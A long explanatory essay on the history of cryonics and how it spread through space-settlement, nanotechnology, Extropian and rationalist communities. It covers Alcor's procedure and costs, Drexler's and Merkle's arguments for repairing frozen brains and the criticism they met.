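# Cryonics among Extropians, Transhumanists, Rationalists and AI-Risk Thinkers

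## What is cryonics, and which communities took it up?

Cryonics is the preservation of people at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later technology will be able to revive them. Its practitioners call the preserved dead "patients". No cryonics organisation has revived a patient, and no complex organism has been revived after the full procedure, as Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* states. Many scientists doubt that cryonics will ever work, and some call it pseudoscience. Advocates generally concede that present medicine cannot revive anybody, but argue that a well-preserved brain may still hold whatever made the patient that particular person, and that future medicine may be able to use it.

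### From deathbed to storage tank

The Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a non-profit in Scottsdale, Arizona, has published one of the most detailed public descriptions of the procedure. Its protocol (Alcor 2010, since revised) describes an ideal that many real cases don't meet. If Alcor has warning that a member is dying, it sends a standby team to the bedside. The wait can last up to a week, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The team may not give even an injection until an authorized person has pronounced legal death.

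The team then quickly moves the patient into a portable bath of ice and water, and a machine compresses the chest so that blood circulates again. Although this looks like resuscitation, its purpose is to carry oxygen and drugs to the brain and to bring heat from the core of the body to the skin, where the ice water can remove it. The drugs include anticoagulants, because clots would block blood vessels that the team needs later. They also include the anaesthetic propofol, which lowers the brain's demand for oxygen and guards against the theoretical possibility that vigorous chest compressions might restore awareness. If the patient is far from Scottsdale, the team also tries to replace the blood with an organ preservation solution for the journey.

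In Alcor's operating room, surgeons then replace the blood, or the solution already substituted for it, with a cryoprotectant, a chemical mixture that works much like antifreeze. Growing ice crystals damage tissue. The cryoprotectant replaces some of the water inside the cells, so that the tissue thickens instead of freezing as it cools further. Below about −125 °C, the liquid is so viscous that it behaves as a solid, like glass (de Wolf and Platt, 2022, *Human Cryopreservation Procedures*). This change, called vitrification, holds molecules in place and stops chemical reactions.

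Alcor takes about two weeks to cool the patient the rest of the way to −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The patient is then stored in a very large thermos flask, which needs regular refilling with liquid nitrogen but no electricity. The last stretch of cooling can crack the glassy body, because different tissues shrink at different rates. Storage at around −140 °C should reduce the cracking. Tomorrow.bio, a company in Berlin, announced the first whole-body tank for storage at that temperature in 2026, though the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* (2026), an advocacy group's news page, described it as still in testing.

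Members can have their whole body preserved or only their head, an option Alcor calls "neuro". The brain has priority either way. Preserving only the head costs less, and people who choose it think that any technology able to repair a preserved brain could also supply a body.

Alcor tries to keep the brain viable, by the standards of today's biology, only until the cryoprotectant goes in. After that, it acknowledges, the toxicity of the chemicals and the stress of cooling make viability impossible to maintain, so it aims only to preserve the brain's fine structure. In worse cases, such as when a member dies suddenly or far away, the team may only be able to cool the patient. Sometimes it can only freeze the patient without any cryoprotectant, which Alcor expects to cause very severe brain injury.

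Laboratory results give advocates some encouragement. Fortune (2024) mentions a rabbit brain that scientists cryopreserved and recovered in near-perfect condition, and human brain tissue that regained normal function after researchers at Fudan University in China froze and thawed it. Neither result comes close to reviving an animal. The rabbit brain kept its structure but was not alive, because the researchers had first fixed it with chemicals. Holger Reinsch, who works on low temperatures at a refrigeration institute in Dresden, told the magazine that reviving a person remains a remote prospect.

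### How members pay

Most people who sign up for cryonics pay through life insurance, and Alcor reports that the vast majority of its members do. The member takes out a policy that names the cryonics organisation as beneficiary, and the payout at death covers the procedure. The organisation invests part of the money to try to fund storage indefinitely.

Prices vary a good deal, partly because organisations include different things in them. *The Total Cost of Biostasis*, an essay from about September 2025, gives a minimum total cost of $220,000 for whole-body preservation at Alcor.

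The Cryonics Institute in Michigan, the other large American organisation, charges its lifetime members $28,000, which does not include a standby team. The essay puts the total with a standby team at about $106,000. An older Alcor sign-up page set the minimum at $80,000 for preserving only the head, when a whole body cost $200,000. For a young and healthy person, premiums for whole-body preservation with Tomorrow.bio start at around $30 a month, although that buys term insurance, which runs out.

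Sparks Brain Preservation, a non-profit in Oregon, currently lists a price of $45,000 for its standard procedure on its *Services* page, also payable by life insurance. Sparks fixes the brain with chemicals and keeps it at refrigerator temperature, so strictly speaking the procedure is not cryonics. Fixation and cryonics are both types of brain preservation, or biostasis.

### Where it came from, and how many people do it

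The cryonics movement began in 1964, when Doubleday published *The Prospect of Immortality* by Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan who proposed freezing the newly dead for possible revival. A year later Karl Werner coined the word "cryonics" to name a New York group he belonged to, which wanted to put the proposal into practice. Fred and Linda Chamberlain, who had each read Ettinger before they met, founded Alcor in California on 23 February 1972. Its first patient, in 1976, was Fred's father, and Ettinger founded the Cryonics Institute the same year. According to Perry's *An Institutional History of Alcor*, Alcor recruited mainly among libertarians from 1972 to 1976, more than a decade before the Extropians existed. Nearly everyone on the team that froze Fred's father came from a single libertarian lecture circle in Los Angeles.

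Cryonics has stayed tiny. At the end of 2021, Alcor had 1,397 members and 189 patients. Its newest figures, 1,442 members and 248 patients, come from CryoComparisons, an anonymous and undated website, so they deserve some caution. The president of the Cryonics Institute (2024) reported 2,255 members and 264 human patients at the start of December that year, and those counts have since risen to 2,322 and 278.

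These totals measure slightly different things. Alcor counts as members only living people who have completed both the legal and the financial arrangements, which is what being "signed up" for cryonics means. The Cryonics Institute also counts its preserved patients, and it sells membership separately from preservation, so some of its members may not have funding in place. Taken at face value, the figures, together with the 750 or so members of Tomorrow.bio, give a little over 4,200 living people, or about one in two million worldwide. The science director of the Russian company KrioRus counts 740 preserved people worldwide, 566 of them in the United States, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯在全球“人体冷冻”数量上位居第二* (2026).

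### Three ideas behind the hope

Alcor generally goes ahead with preservation even when a patient has arrived late and in poor condition, on the grounds that in most cases nobody can establish whether the information in the brain is gone. This reasoning relies on an unusual definition of death. Doctors pronounce death when they can no longer restore the heartbeat or the working of the brain, and that line has moved as medicine has improved. **Information-theoretic death** is the point at which no technology, however advanced, could infer the brain structure that encodes the person. Cryonicists hope that their patients are like a shredded letter, which someone with all the strips could still piece together, and not like a letter that has been burned and its ashes stirred. The engineer Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle offered the best-known arguments about how patients could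 be restored, both relying on machines that would repair tissue molecule by molecule.

**Patternism** is the view that a person survives if the right pattern of information survives, whatever matter carries it, just as a novel survives the loss of its manuscript if a faithful copy exists. If a future clinic rebuilt a patient's brain exactly from new atoms, then on this view the patient would wake up. A critic would reply that the person who woke up would be someone else with the patient's memories.

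The disagreement matters most for **uploading**, running a person's mind on a computer from a scan of the brain. If a laboratory cut a preserved brain into thin slices, imaged them all and reconstructed the whole network in software, and the program then recalled the patient's childhood, a patternist could count that as a successful revival even though the original brain no longer existed. Cryonics does not require anyone to accept this, since a member may hope only for the repair of the original brain. But the choice of preservation method can depend on it. *The Total Cost of Biostasis* recommends chemical fixation only to readers who expect it to prove reversible, or who expect uploading to be possible and regard it as a form of survival.

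### The communities

A series of small, overlapping communities took up cryonics, mostly in the United States. The earliest was the L5 Society, which Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel founded in 1975 to promote the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plans for cities in space. Drexler was active in it as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He then turned to molecular nanotechnology, the proposed machines that would build and repair things molecule by molecule, and set up the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson to prepare for them. The institute, which dates its founding to 1987, later hosted *Cryonics Sign-Up Q&A + Demo*, a session on how to enrol.

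One of the two speakers at that session was Max More, a philosopher who had joined Alcor in 1986 as its 67th member and founded a British branch the same year, according to Live Forever Club's *Max More*. In 1988 More and the lawyer Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy*. Its followers, the Extropians, were libertarian transhumanists. They believed that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death, and that governments should not interfere. From 1991 they debated on a mailing list whose contributors came to include the economist Robin Hanson and the cryptographer Hal Finney. The list's successor is still running, and in April 2026 Clark shared a *New Scientist* item there (*Huge leap for brain preservation*, 2026).

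Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, joined the Extropian list as a teenager. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and around the same time he started his own mailing list, SL4. The name stood for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling an idea about the future is. The institute at first meant to build a superhuman AI, but it turned to the danger that such a system might destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, which people now call AI risk. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

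The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (2005–2024) in Oxford and worked there on threats to human survival with Anders Sandberg, Toby Ord and others. Bostrom and Sandberg had both written for the Extropian list. In November 2006, Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing Overcoming Bias, a blog about human error and how to correct for it, with the institute's sponsorship. Yudkowsky's essays moved to a new site, LessWrong, in 2009, and the readers and writers of the two blogs became the rationalist community.

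Cryonics members turn up in one after another of these groups, often among the founders, and surveys of LessWrong readers have found sign-up rates far above one in two million. If members were scattered at random through the population, a group of a few thousand people would almost certainly contain none. Part of the explanation is clear from the chronology, which shows that the groups shared people. They were therefore never independent samples, and an interest that Drexler or More brought into one group could easily spread to the next. This explains how cryonics spread better than it explains why the interest lasted. Nothing in the stated purpose of a space-settlement society, an Oxford research institute or a blog about cognitive bias calls for signing up for cryonics. The rationalists in particular aimed to hold no belief more firmly than the evidence allowed, and when they took up cryonics,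 no one had been revived in the roughly forty years it had been practiced.

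## Why did nanotechnology draw engineers to cryonics?

For its first twenty years, cryonics had a method for storing people but no account of how to revive them. Ettinger had written that future machines might repair frozen cells, molecule by molecule if necessary, but he gave no figures and didn't explain how such machines could be developed. Other advocates pointed to spaceflight and genetic engineering as signs that medicine would find a way. The historian McCray writes in *California Dreamin'* that cryonicists at first left the details of revival largely unexplained, and that a possible answer appeared only in the mid-1980s, with nanotechnology.

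Nobody could judge whether a brain had been frozen well enough without knowing what future doctors would be able to repair. A frozen brain would be beyond saving if they could do little more than restart a heart, but a great deal of damage would be tolerable if they could put any molecule back where it belongs. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler wrote that before cell repair machines became a clear prospect, the requirements for successful preservation had "remained grossly uncertain".

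Drexler had once dismissed cryonics. In a talk published as *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (1985), he recalled wondering as a student whether high pressure might let an organism cool without freezing. He learned that pressure also does damage, and decided that the cryonicists were "probably a bunch of crazies". Years later, he was studying molecular machinery for other reasons when it occurred to him that such machines could repair frozen tissue. He found Ettinger's book in the MIT library only after that.

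### The Lake Tahoe talk

Drexler gave that talk on 25 May 1985, at a life extension festival at Lake Tahoe. He began with established biology, describing machines that already exist in nature. Inside every cell, ribosomes read a chemical tape and build proteins from it, much as an automated machine tool follows a program to cut parts. Some bacteria swim using a reversible rotary motor. Biologists can take a virus called T4 apart into its proteins, mix the parts in the right sequence and get working viruses back.

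Drexler next claimed that engineers could learn to design such machines. In 1985, laboratories could already make almost any protein by writing the DNA for it, but chemists could not predict how a protein chain would fold, so they did not know which chains to make. Drexler replied that designing a protein should be easier than predicting how a natural one folds. Natural proteins evolved to fold correctly, whether or not chemists could predict the result, but a designer can choose chains that strongly favour a single shape. This part of the forecast has held up well. In 2006, Drexler reported in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that designing and making a new protein took weeks.

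Drexler expected protein machines to then build tougher machines, which would lead to what he called assemblers. These devices would hold reactive molecules and place them precisely, so they could build almost any stable arrangement of atoms, including copies of themselves. He estimated that a single assembler could multiply into a ton of them in about a day. Here he had moved from observation to extrapolation, since nobody had built an assembler, and nobody has since.

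In the talk's best-known calculation, Drexler compared the wires on the chips of the time, which were about three microns (millionths of a metre) wide, with the rods of an imagined mechanical computer. The computer would send signals by pushing and pulling these rods, each a single chain of carbon atoms about three ångströms thick. The rods would be ten thousand times thinner than the wires, so the same circuit would take up 10,000³, or a trillion, times less volume. The processor of an Apple Macintosh would then fit into less than a thousandth of a cubic micron, and about a million of them would fit into a human cell if they left no room for anything else. Drexler added that more detailed estimates came within 50 per cent of the trillionfold ratio. The arithmetic is sound, but it is only about the size of the parts and rests on the assumption that somebody can make them.

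Drexler needed the computers because repair is harder than growth. A growing cell follows its program without having to recognise anything complicated, but a repair machine must work out what a damaged structure used to be. Drexler's machine would identify each molecule by touch, look up its proper form, and replace the faulty pieces with good ones. He had a biological precedent for each of these operations. Antibodies recognise molecules, digestive enzymes take them apart, and white blood cells travel through tissue.

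These precedents show that each operation is possible somewhere, but not that one computer-controlled device could perform all of them in sequence, trillions of times over. They also come from warm, wet tissue, whereas a cryonics patient is solid. That difference became a main point of dispute a few years later.

In one exchange with the audience, Drexler recast a medical problem that nobody knew how to approach as a very large computing job, which helps explain why programmers took to the idea. A listener worried that each link in a protein chain might suffer several kinds of injury, each needing its own tool. Drexler answered that the machine need only read the chain into memory, and after that "we're in data processing land".

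### The indirect approach

Drexler also gave the cryonicists at Lake Tahoe advice on recruitment. They usually began by asking people whether they wanted to avoid death, and met massive resistance. He attributed this to evolution. Throughout history, people who spent their time trying to escape death had wasted it, so minds and cultures had adapted to accept death. He suggested talking instead about nanotechnology, which involved matters engineers already cared about, such as cheap spacecraft, new weapons and sudden shifts of economic power. Anyone who followed the argument about molecular machines would see that they could repair cells, and could draw the conclusion about cryonics unprompted. He told the cryonicists to use the more conventional worries to interest people in nanotechnology and then "reap the resulting harvest of interest in cryonics".

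His evidence came from MIT, where he had given a four-day seminar on nanotechnology, including a day on cell repair. When the conversation that day turned to freezing damage, he said, he told the students that it seemed repairable. Later, at a retreat in New Hampshire, he found that members of the Nanotechnology Study Group were motivated chiefly by the technology's danger and promise, but had also become "intellectually convinced immortalists, as a side effect". Several of them read a draft of his book and urged him to give the cryonics chapter a more explicit title to help sales. Drexler was less sure that this would work with readers who had not been through the same discussions.

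This is Drexler's own account of persuading people who had already chosen to spend several days on the subject. He did not say how many he convinced or whether any of them signed up. Still, it is plausible that an engineer who had accepted the premises one at a time, for reasons unrelated to dying, might find it awkward to back out when they led to cryonics.

Drexler used a similar method on experts. For *Engines of Creation*, he asked Gene Brown, the chairman of MIT's biology department, whether artificial molecular machines might one day separate and repair proteins that chemical fixation had bound together. He asked the neuroanatomist Walle Nauta whether long-term memory is reflected in the number and distribution of proteins in the brain's neurons. Both broadly agreed and let him quote them. Drexler had deliberately not mentioned the medical implications to either, so that feelings about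 death would not bias their answers. But because Brown and Nauta didn't know what the premises they endorsed were for, they had no reason to bring up what might go wrong in a frozen brain.

*Engines of Creation* brought the argument to a much larger audience. Three of its chapters deal with healing and long life, and the last of these is about biostasis. Drexler answers the objection that nobody has shown biostasis to work by saying that a demand for proof now assumes medicine has nearly reached its limits. He is right that we can infer little about twenty-second-century medicine from today's failure to revive anybody. But people could use the same reply to defend any preservation method, even a bad one, so the case for biostasis has to rest on what repair machines could do.

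Drexler guessed that revival was three to ten decades away. He thought the technology had excellent odds of working, and that most of the uncertainty was about whether humanity would survive, develop it and use it to revive people.

He had grounds for that worry, since two chapters later the book turns to "Engines of Destruction", where Drexler warns that replicating assemblers and thinking machines threaten life on Earth. Artificial bacteria, he writes in a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as gray goo. He considered nanotechnology more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and had said at Lake Tahoe that he would rather see its worst uses come later than sooner. Readers of *Engines* therefore encountered both revival and extinction as possible consequences of the same technology. Drexler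 also thought that people who expect to live a long time would take more interest in the future and do more to prepare for its dangers.

### Merkle counts the molecules

Drexler had sketched how repair might work. Ralph Merkle, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, worked out what repairing a whole human brain would require. He moved to the Xerox PARC laboratory in Palo Alto in 1988 and joined Alcor in 1989, according to Alcor's biography of him. In October 1989 Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics*, published the first version of his analysis, which ran to 24 pages. Its editors called the paper, as far as they knew, the first detailed examination of the computing that repair would require. A short version, *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), appeared in the journal *Medical Hypotheses*, and Merkle (1994) is a revision of the long one.

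Merkle's simplest scheme would take the brain apart and rebuild it rather than repair it in place. While the tissue was still frozen, machines would split it along clean fractures into smaller and smaller pieces, and record the type, position and orientation of every molecule. Computers would work out from this record what the healthy brain looked like, and machines would rebuild it to that plan. The machines would store the original molecules, so patients who wanted them back could have them. Merkle compares the scheme to fixing a car by taking it apart, cleaning every piece and reassembling it. He admits that nobody would fix a broken carburettor that way, but it shows that even a badly damaged car can be fixed.

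A human brain contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ protein molecules and 2 × 10²³ lipids, the fatty molecules that form membranes. A ribosome takes about ten seconds to make a typical protein. Merkle multiplies this by ten to cover analysis, repair and transport, which gives 100 seconds per protein. He allows one second per lipid because lipids are about a hundred times lighter. A single machine would therefore need 3.2 × 10²³ seconds. Finishing in 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, would take 3.2 × 10¹⁵ machines, with a total weight between 5 and 53 grams.

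Energy limits the amount of computing available. Merkle calculated the cost of collecting sunlight on cheap desert land, assuming that nanotechnology would make solar cells cost almost nothing, and found that 10¹⁵ joules would cost less than $10,000. At 10⁻²² joules per logic operation, ten times Drexler's estimate, that is enough energy for 10³⁷ operations. Spread over three years, this equals the raw computing power of roughly ten trillion human brains. Each speck of tissue five microns across could have the equivalent of its own human analyst working full-time for those three years.

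These estimates could be far off without ruling out Merkle's scheme. If he were wrong by a factor of ten thousand and the job needed half a tonne of machines, they would no longer fit inside a skull, but his scheme doesn't require them to. The calculation doesn't show whether the frozen brain still contains the information. Merkle argues separately that it does, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

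Most of the neuroscientists Merkle quotes believe that long-term memory depends on lasting physical changes at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. One estimate puts a person's long-term memory at only about 10⁹ bits, while the brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ synapses. Merkle infers that about a million synapses store each bit, and that freezing is unlikely to destroy all trace of such large structures. This is the weakest step in the paper, because it divides one very rough figure by another and because a million synapses could hold a memory jointly without each holding a separate copy of it.

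Merkle has stronger evidence about the delay between death and cooling. In one experiment, the neurologist Konstantin Hossmann cut off the blood supply to the brains of 143 cats for an hour at near-normal body temperature. Spontaneous electrical activity returned in half of them, and one cat lived for a year with only minor disturbances. A brain that can start up again after an hour has evidently kept most of its structure. But Merkle describes a study of five human patients in which one brain had lost about four-fifths of its tissue to a fluid-filled cavity, and he accepts that preserving that patient would have achieved nothing. He concludes that the evidence supports, but does not prove, the view that the information lasts at least a few hours.

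### A cryobiologist replies

Alcor's magazine also printed the most serious criticism of Merkle's first version, by the cryobiologist Gregory Fahy. He was sympathetic to the project and thought that a successful argument would refute his doubting colleagues, but Fahy (1991), in *Molecular Repair of the Brain*, concluded that Merkle had not supplied one.

Fahy objected that enzymes make and break bonds by drawing on heat from their surroundings, and that this heat is missing at −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Living cells are therefore no evidence that repair would work at that temperature, he argued, and Merkle could not assume it would run at the speed of a ribosome. Fahy also pointed out that a brain can't be healthy when it is that cold. A healthy cell is full of liquid water and contains no cryoprotectant, so a perfectly restored one would fill with ice as soon as it began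 to warm. Above all, he found the proposal vague. Merkle had explained how to count the molecules and pay for the electricity, but had said very little about how to reassemble a brain.

Merkle conceded that he had not written the part on rebuilding, and complained that Fahy had invented proposals in order to refute them. On chemistry, he answered that some molecular fragments, called radicals, are so reactive that they bond with almost no help from heat. They are unmanageable in ordinary chemistry because they react with whatever they touch, but a machine that controlled what they touched could use them at any temperature. On warming, he readily adopted Fahy's suggestion to build the brain with cryoprotectant already in it and warm it slowly. He considered much of the rest a misunderstanding. Fahy had asked how anyone could close a crack in a frozen nerve fibre, but in Merkle's scheme the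 fibre exists at that stage only as a database entry, which can be edited to repair the crack.

The reply deals well with the difficulties of mending tissue in place, but it answers the charge of vagueness less well. The 1994 version describes several ways of rebuilding, but all of them depend on machines that exist only as calculations. Merkle also did not really answer another of Fahy's points, that tissue that has lost more of its function has usually lost more of its structure, which leaves a computer less to work from.

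Fahy never ruled out repair, and he later wrote the foreword to *Cryostasis Revival*, a book by the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas, which *Cryonics* (2022) featured on its cover. Among enthusiasts, Merkle's paper shifted the burden of proof to skeptics. Robert Bradbury asked on the Extropian list whether anyone who had read the paper could still think cryonics infeasible, and if so, where exactly Merkle had gone wrong. Finney (2000) quoted and answered his message in *Re: CRYONICS*.

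### From space colonies to Palo Alto

Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, moved from Massachusetts to Silicon Valley in 1985. The Foresight Institute's own history dates its founding to 1986, when *Engines* was published, although the institute elsewhere gives 1987. Drexler and Peterson first recruited from the people they knew best, who were space enthusiasts.

Keith Henson, the L5 Society's co-founder, had known Drexler since the mid-1970s. In *Re: incomprehensible changes?*, Henson (1997) recalls that he heard about nanotechnology very early and, after thinking it over for a long time, concluded that it made no sense to be among the last people to die for good. He signed up with Alcor and, as a volunteer, helped freeze about twenty of its patients. He later did some of the surgery himself, connecting patients to the bypass machine that pumps in the cryoprotectant.

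Others followed the same path, at least as far as nanotechnology. Phil Salin, a Stanford business student who admired the economist Friedrich Hayek, started a private rocket company with James Bennett and Salin's wife, Gayle Pergamit. Bennett later helped launch Foresight, and Pergamit wrote a popular book on nanotechnology with Drexler and Peterson. The group was libertarian, like Alcor's earliest recruits.

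Two established scientists gave the circle some standing. The physicist Gerald Feinberg of Columbia University and Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, sat on Foresight's board, and McCray describes both as vocal advocates of cryonics. Minsky supervised Drexler's doctoral work and wrote the foreword to *Engines*. Feinberg had discussed freezing people in *Physics Today* in 1966, two decades before *Engines* came out, so his interest in cryonics did not come from Drexler's machines.

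The programmers came to cryonics through Xanadu, a project to build a worldwide hypertext network long before the web. Drexler consulted for it. John Walker, whose software company Autodesk paid for much of the work, took up nanotechnology after reading *Engines*. In December 1990 a *San Jose Mercury News* feature on local cryonicists profiled several "nerds on ice", some of them from Xanadu. One said that techies will dive into things before they are widely accepted.

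Peterson told McCray that programmers are used to controlling discrete things exactly, and that they loved the idea of doing with atoms what they already did with bits. McCray adds that the technological enthusiasts of this period mostly asked whether an invention was possible, and rarely whether it was needed or would make money. Cryonics looks much more encouraging to an engineer who asks only whether the laws of physics forbid revival than to a doctor who asks whether it has worked on patients, which it has not.

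It is hard to say how many people nanotechnology brought to cryonics. Alcor's membership tripled between 1987 and 1990, just after *Engines* appeared, but McCray connects this growth with a general rise in technological optimism. Individual histories are better evidence, though there are few of them. Michael Seidl, a lawyer on Alcor's board with a doctorate in English, dates his interest to the summer of 1990, when he read *Engines* and Minsky's *The Society of Mind* almost together. He joined eight years later. *A very cool way to raise the dead* (Mullins, 2000) reports that Merkle wore an Alcor bracelet and that Drexler was also a client. Edge reported that nearly everyone in the lab at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company where Merkle later worked, was deeply committed to the idea of being frozen, though it is unclear how many had contracts.

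Cryonics also gave nanotechnology some of its earliest supporters. In April 1984, two years before Drexler's book, Alcor's magazine suggested "molecular engineering" as an answer to the problem of revival. Cryonicists were among the first groups to embrace Drexler, who had told them how to recruit nanotechnology supporters to cryonics.

### What the connection cost

Most chemists did not believe in assemblers. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who in the early 1990s had often cited Drexler's writings to drum up support for the field. By 2001 he was arguing that assemblers were impossible, because a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once and a device controlling each of them would need more fingers than could fit into the space. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they held. Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes bring reactive molecules together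 without such fingers, and that assemblers would not need them either. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler had always meant protein machines to be a first stage, with later machines working in a vacuum, but he could not point to an example of the later machines.

A National Research Council committee reviewed the question in 2006 and reported that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems might eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *K. Eric Drexler*. Drexler welcomed this as the first informed judgment in twenty years, but it is a problem for Merkle's estimate, which needs figures for those quantities. Merkle's wide margins could absorb a large error in speed, but not the possibility that the machines cannot work at all. Foresight offered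 $250,000 in 1996 to the first team to build a working nanoscale robot arm and computing device, and the prize was still unclaimed twenty years later.

The dispute left Drexler sidelined, and officials and scientists largely ignored him when they planned the American government's nanotechnology programme in the late 1990s. McCray thinks that the enthusiasm of life extension advocates did nothing to help Drexler win over academic scientists, and quotes Calvin Quate, a Stanford engineering professor, who said in 1991 that Drexler was "too far out". Quate's remark does not single out cryonics, though. Drexler himself blames popular fantasies about "gray goo", in which swarms of "nanobots" eat the world. He tried to correct that picture by proposing a desktop factory in place of self-copying assemblers. Foresight's history also lists gray goo as a major impediment, and adds that scientists did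 not want the public to expect medical miracles from them. Reviving frozen people would count as one. Cryonics probably did some harm to Drexler's standing, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the other causes.

In *Engines*, Drexler had assured cryonicists that other people would develop cell repair for their own purposes, to build better computers and to heal themselves, so patients only had to wait. Merkle's *Revival of Alcor Patients* (2018) says instead that the cryonics community would probably have to play a major part in developing the repair machines itself. Drexler became a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, where, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, his work has focused on AI risk, a danger he had also written about in 1986.

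## What place did cryonics have among the Extropians?

Drexler advised cryonicists to interest people in nanotechnology first and let them find their own way to cryonics. Max More began with cryonics, signing up two years before he started his magazine. He grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and became interested in life extension at 16 or 17, according to *Frozen in Time* (Boston, 2016). According to *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story in the British newspaper *The Observer*, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor while he was studying philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. More told McClellan that science fiction, libertarian economics and life extension had appealed to him as a teenager because they all promised to overcome limits, among which he counted both gravity and death.

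After starting Alcor's British branch, More moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person over time. There he met Tom Morrow, who in January 1988 coined the word "extropy" as a counterpart to entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. They used it as the title of their magazine. In 1990 they founded the Extropy Institute, a non-profit that More later ran from an upstairs room of his apartment in Marina del Rey. The institute also hosted the mailing list.

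More kept working for cryonics throughout. The cover of *Cryonics* (1991), an issue of Alcor's magazine, shows him with the team about to move a frozen patient into a storage tank, and the issue includes his column, "Immortalist Philosophy". Ten months later, *Cryonics* (1992) recommended the Extropian list to Alcor's members for its "frequent references to cryonics". The two organisations also shared helpers. When More published a new version of the Extropian principles in 1996, he singled out three people for their comments on the drafts. One was Ralph Whelan, who appears in the 1991 cover photograph and was editing Alcor's magazine by 1994. Another, Derek Ryan, had helped Whelan with a cover.

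### What the movement asked of its members

The Extropians' principles were the nearest thing they had to a creed. More (1996) posted a version to the list, *The Extropian Principles*, in which the first of five principles is "Boundless Expansion", which includes seeking "an unlimited lifespan". More calls it absurd to accept natural limits to life meekly, and finds no rational support for an afterlife. He mentions cryonics only once, by its other name, when he writes that Extropians examine "any plausible means of conquering death, including interim measures like biostasis". He then mentions uploading as a long-term possibility.

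Cryonics was therefore a stopgap for people who would die before anything better arrived, and a reader could "examine" it without signing anything. It ranks similarly in the reading list. None of the ten books More recommends starting with is wholly about cryonics, though *Engines of Creation* is among them. Ettinger's two books and Alcor's introduction, *Cryonics: Reaching for Tomorrow*, appear further down.

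To join the Extropy Institute, people filled in a form and paid $30 a year. In *Extropy Institute information*, a membership notice sent to the list, More (1997) welcomed everyone who shared the institute's goals. He promised articles on anti-ageing drugs, encryption, artificial wombs and how to abolish income tax, but did not mention cryonics. The institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, which dates from the 2000s, states explicitly that people who all want longer lives may disagree about whether cryonics is "a worthwhile backup option in the meantime".

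### Cryonics in daily life

Two magazine profiles made the Extropians known outside their circle. The first, in *Wired* in October 1994, presented them as a new Californian subculture. According to the retelling in The New Republic's *Inside the Tech Industry's Obsession With Immortality*, they hoped to become more than human and imagined a future in which people would download their brains and preserve them for posterity.

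McClellan's article, published the following March, shows more clearly how cryonics fitted into members' lives. He spent a Sunday with a group of them in a Culver City apartment, where they discussed how to keep the institute going. The institute had about 360 paying members, and another 500 people followed the mailing list.

One of the people there was Regina Pancake, who made props for science fiction films and television. She had signed up to be frozen after a car crash shook her badly, and had become involved with the Extropians about four years before the interview. She told McClellan that signing up immediately gives a person a practical stake in the future. McClellan adds that many members had come through cryonics, as she had. If he is right, some recruits already had contracts when they arrived, so a high rate of sign-ups in the group would be weak evidence that its ideas persuaded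 people to sign up.

Romana Machado, a software engineer at Apple, had published a web essay called "Five Things You Can Do To Fight Entropy Now". She told readers to look after their minds, look after their bodies, plan their finances, learn to defend themselves and get a cryonics contract. The first four were common self-help advice at the time, and Machado evidently thought the fifth was just as ordinary a precaution. Four years later, one member recalled the essay on the list as a page on the institute's own website, and another supplied the correct title and author.

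The Extropians also had their own terms for death and cryonics. They tended to call death "de-animation", which makes it sound reversible. "Cryocrastination" meant intending to sign up for cryonics but putting it off. They probably wouldn't have needed the word unless many of them were delaying and felt they shouldn't be. The word has outlasted the institute, and it came up again when More was a guest on the London Futurists podcast.

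More defended cryonics to McClellan by comparing it with the alternatives. An American philosophy teacher of his had called it ghastly, but had to admit having no rational argument against it. More asked which was more ghastly, a clean container or a grave full of worms, then described what a cremation furnace does to a skull.

In August 1999, Spike Jones told the list that he had found cryonics "most distasteful" and had been willing to try almost anything else that might keep him alive until he could upload. He changed his mind after Drexler pointed out that the only other options were to be burned or eaten by microbes. When Robert Bradbury asked where Drexler had first presented this idea, More replied that Drexler deserved credit for many things but not for this one, which More had known for at least twelve years. The comparison is a good answer to disgust, since every way of disposing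 of a body is unpleasant to think about, but it doesn't show that cryonics works, and it leaves out the price.

At the Extropians' first conference, EXTRO 1, in 1994, Merkle presented a paper that applied ideas from codebreaking to the repair of frozen brains. The paper was soon cited in a debate in Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics*. Thomas Donaldson, a regular contributor, had pointed out that a computer trying to work out where displaced molecules belonged might face more possible arrangements than there are atoms in the observable universe. Tad Hogg replied in a letter late that year that the computer need not try every arrangement, because the damaged tissue supplies a first guess, and small corrections to a good guess often reach a solution quickly. Where the local evidence was ambiguous, he wrote, the computer could use the statistical method in Merkle's paper to look for the most likely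 original arrangement.

Hogg thought it would be surprising if brain repair were one of the rare search problems that are hard. But he granted that the real difficulty would be stating the problem, which meant learning how freezing does its damage and what would count as an adequate repair. Until someone had done that, nobody could tell whether the problem was a hard one. He also tightened the idea of information-theoretic death by pointing out that a patient escapes it only if the information survives in the tissue and a computer can recover it in a feasible amount of time.

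### Members who doubted or delayed

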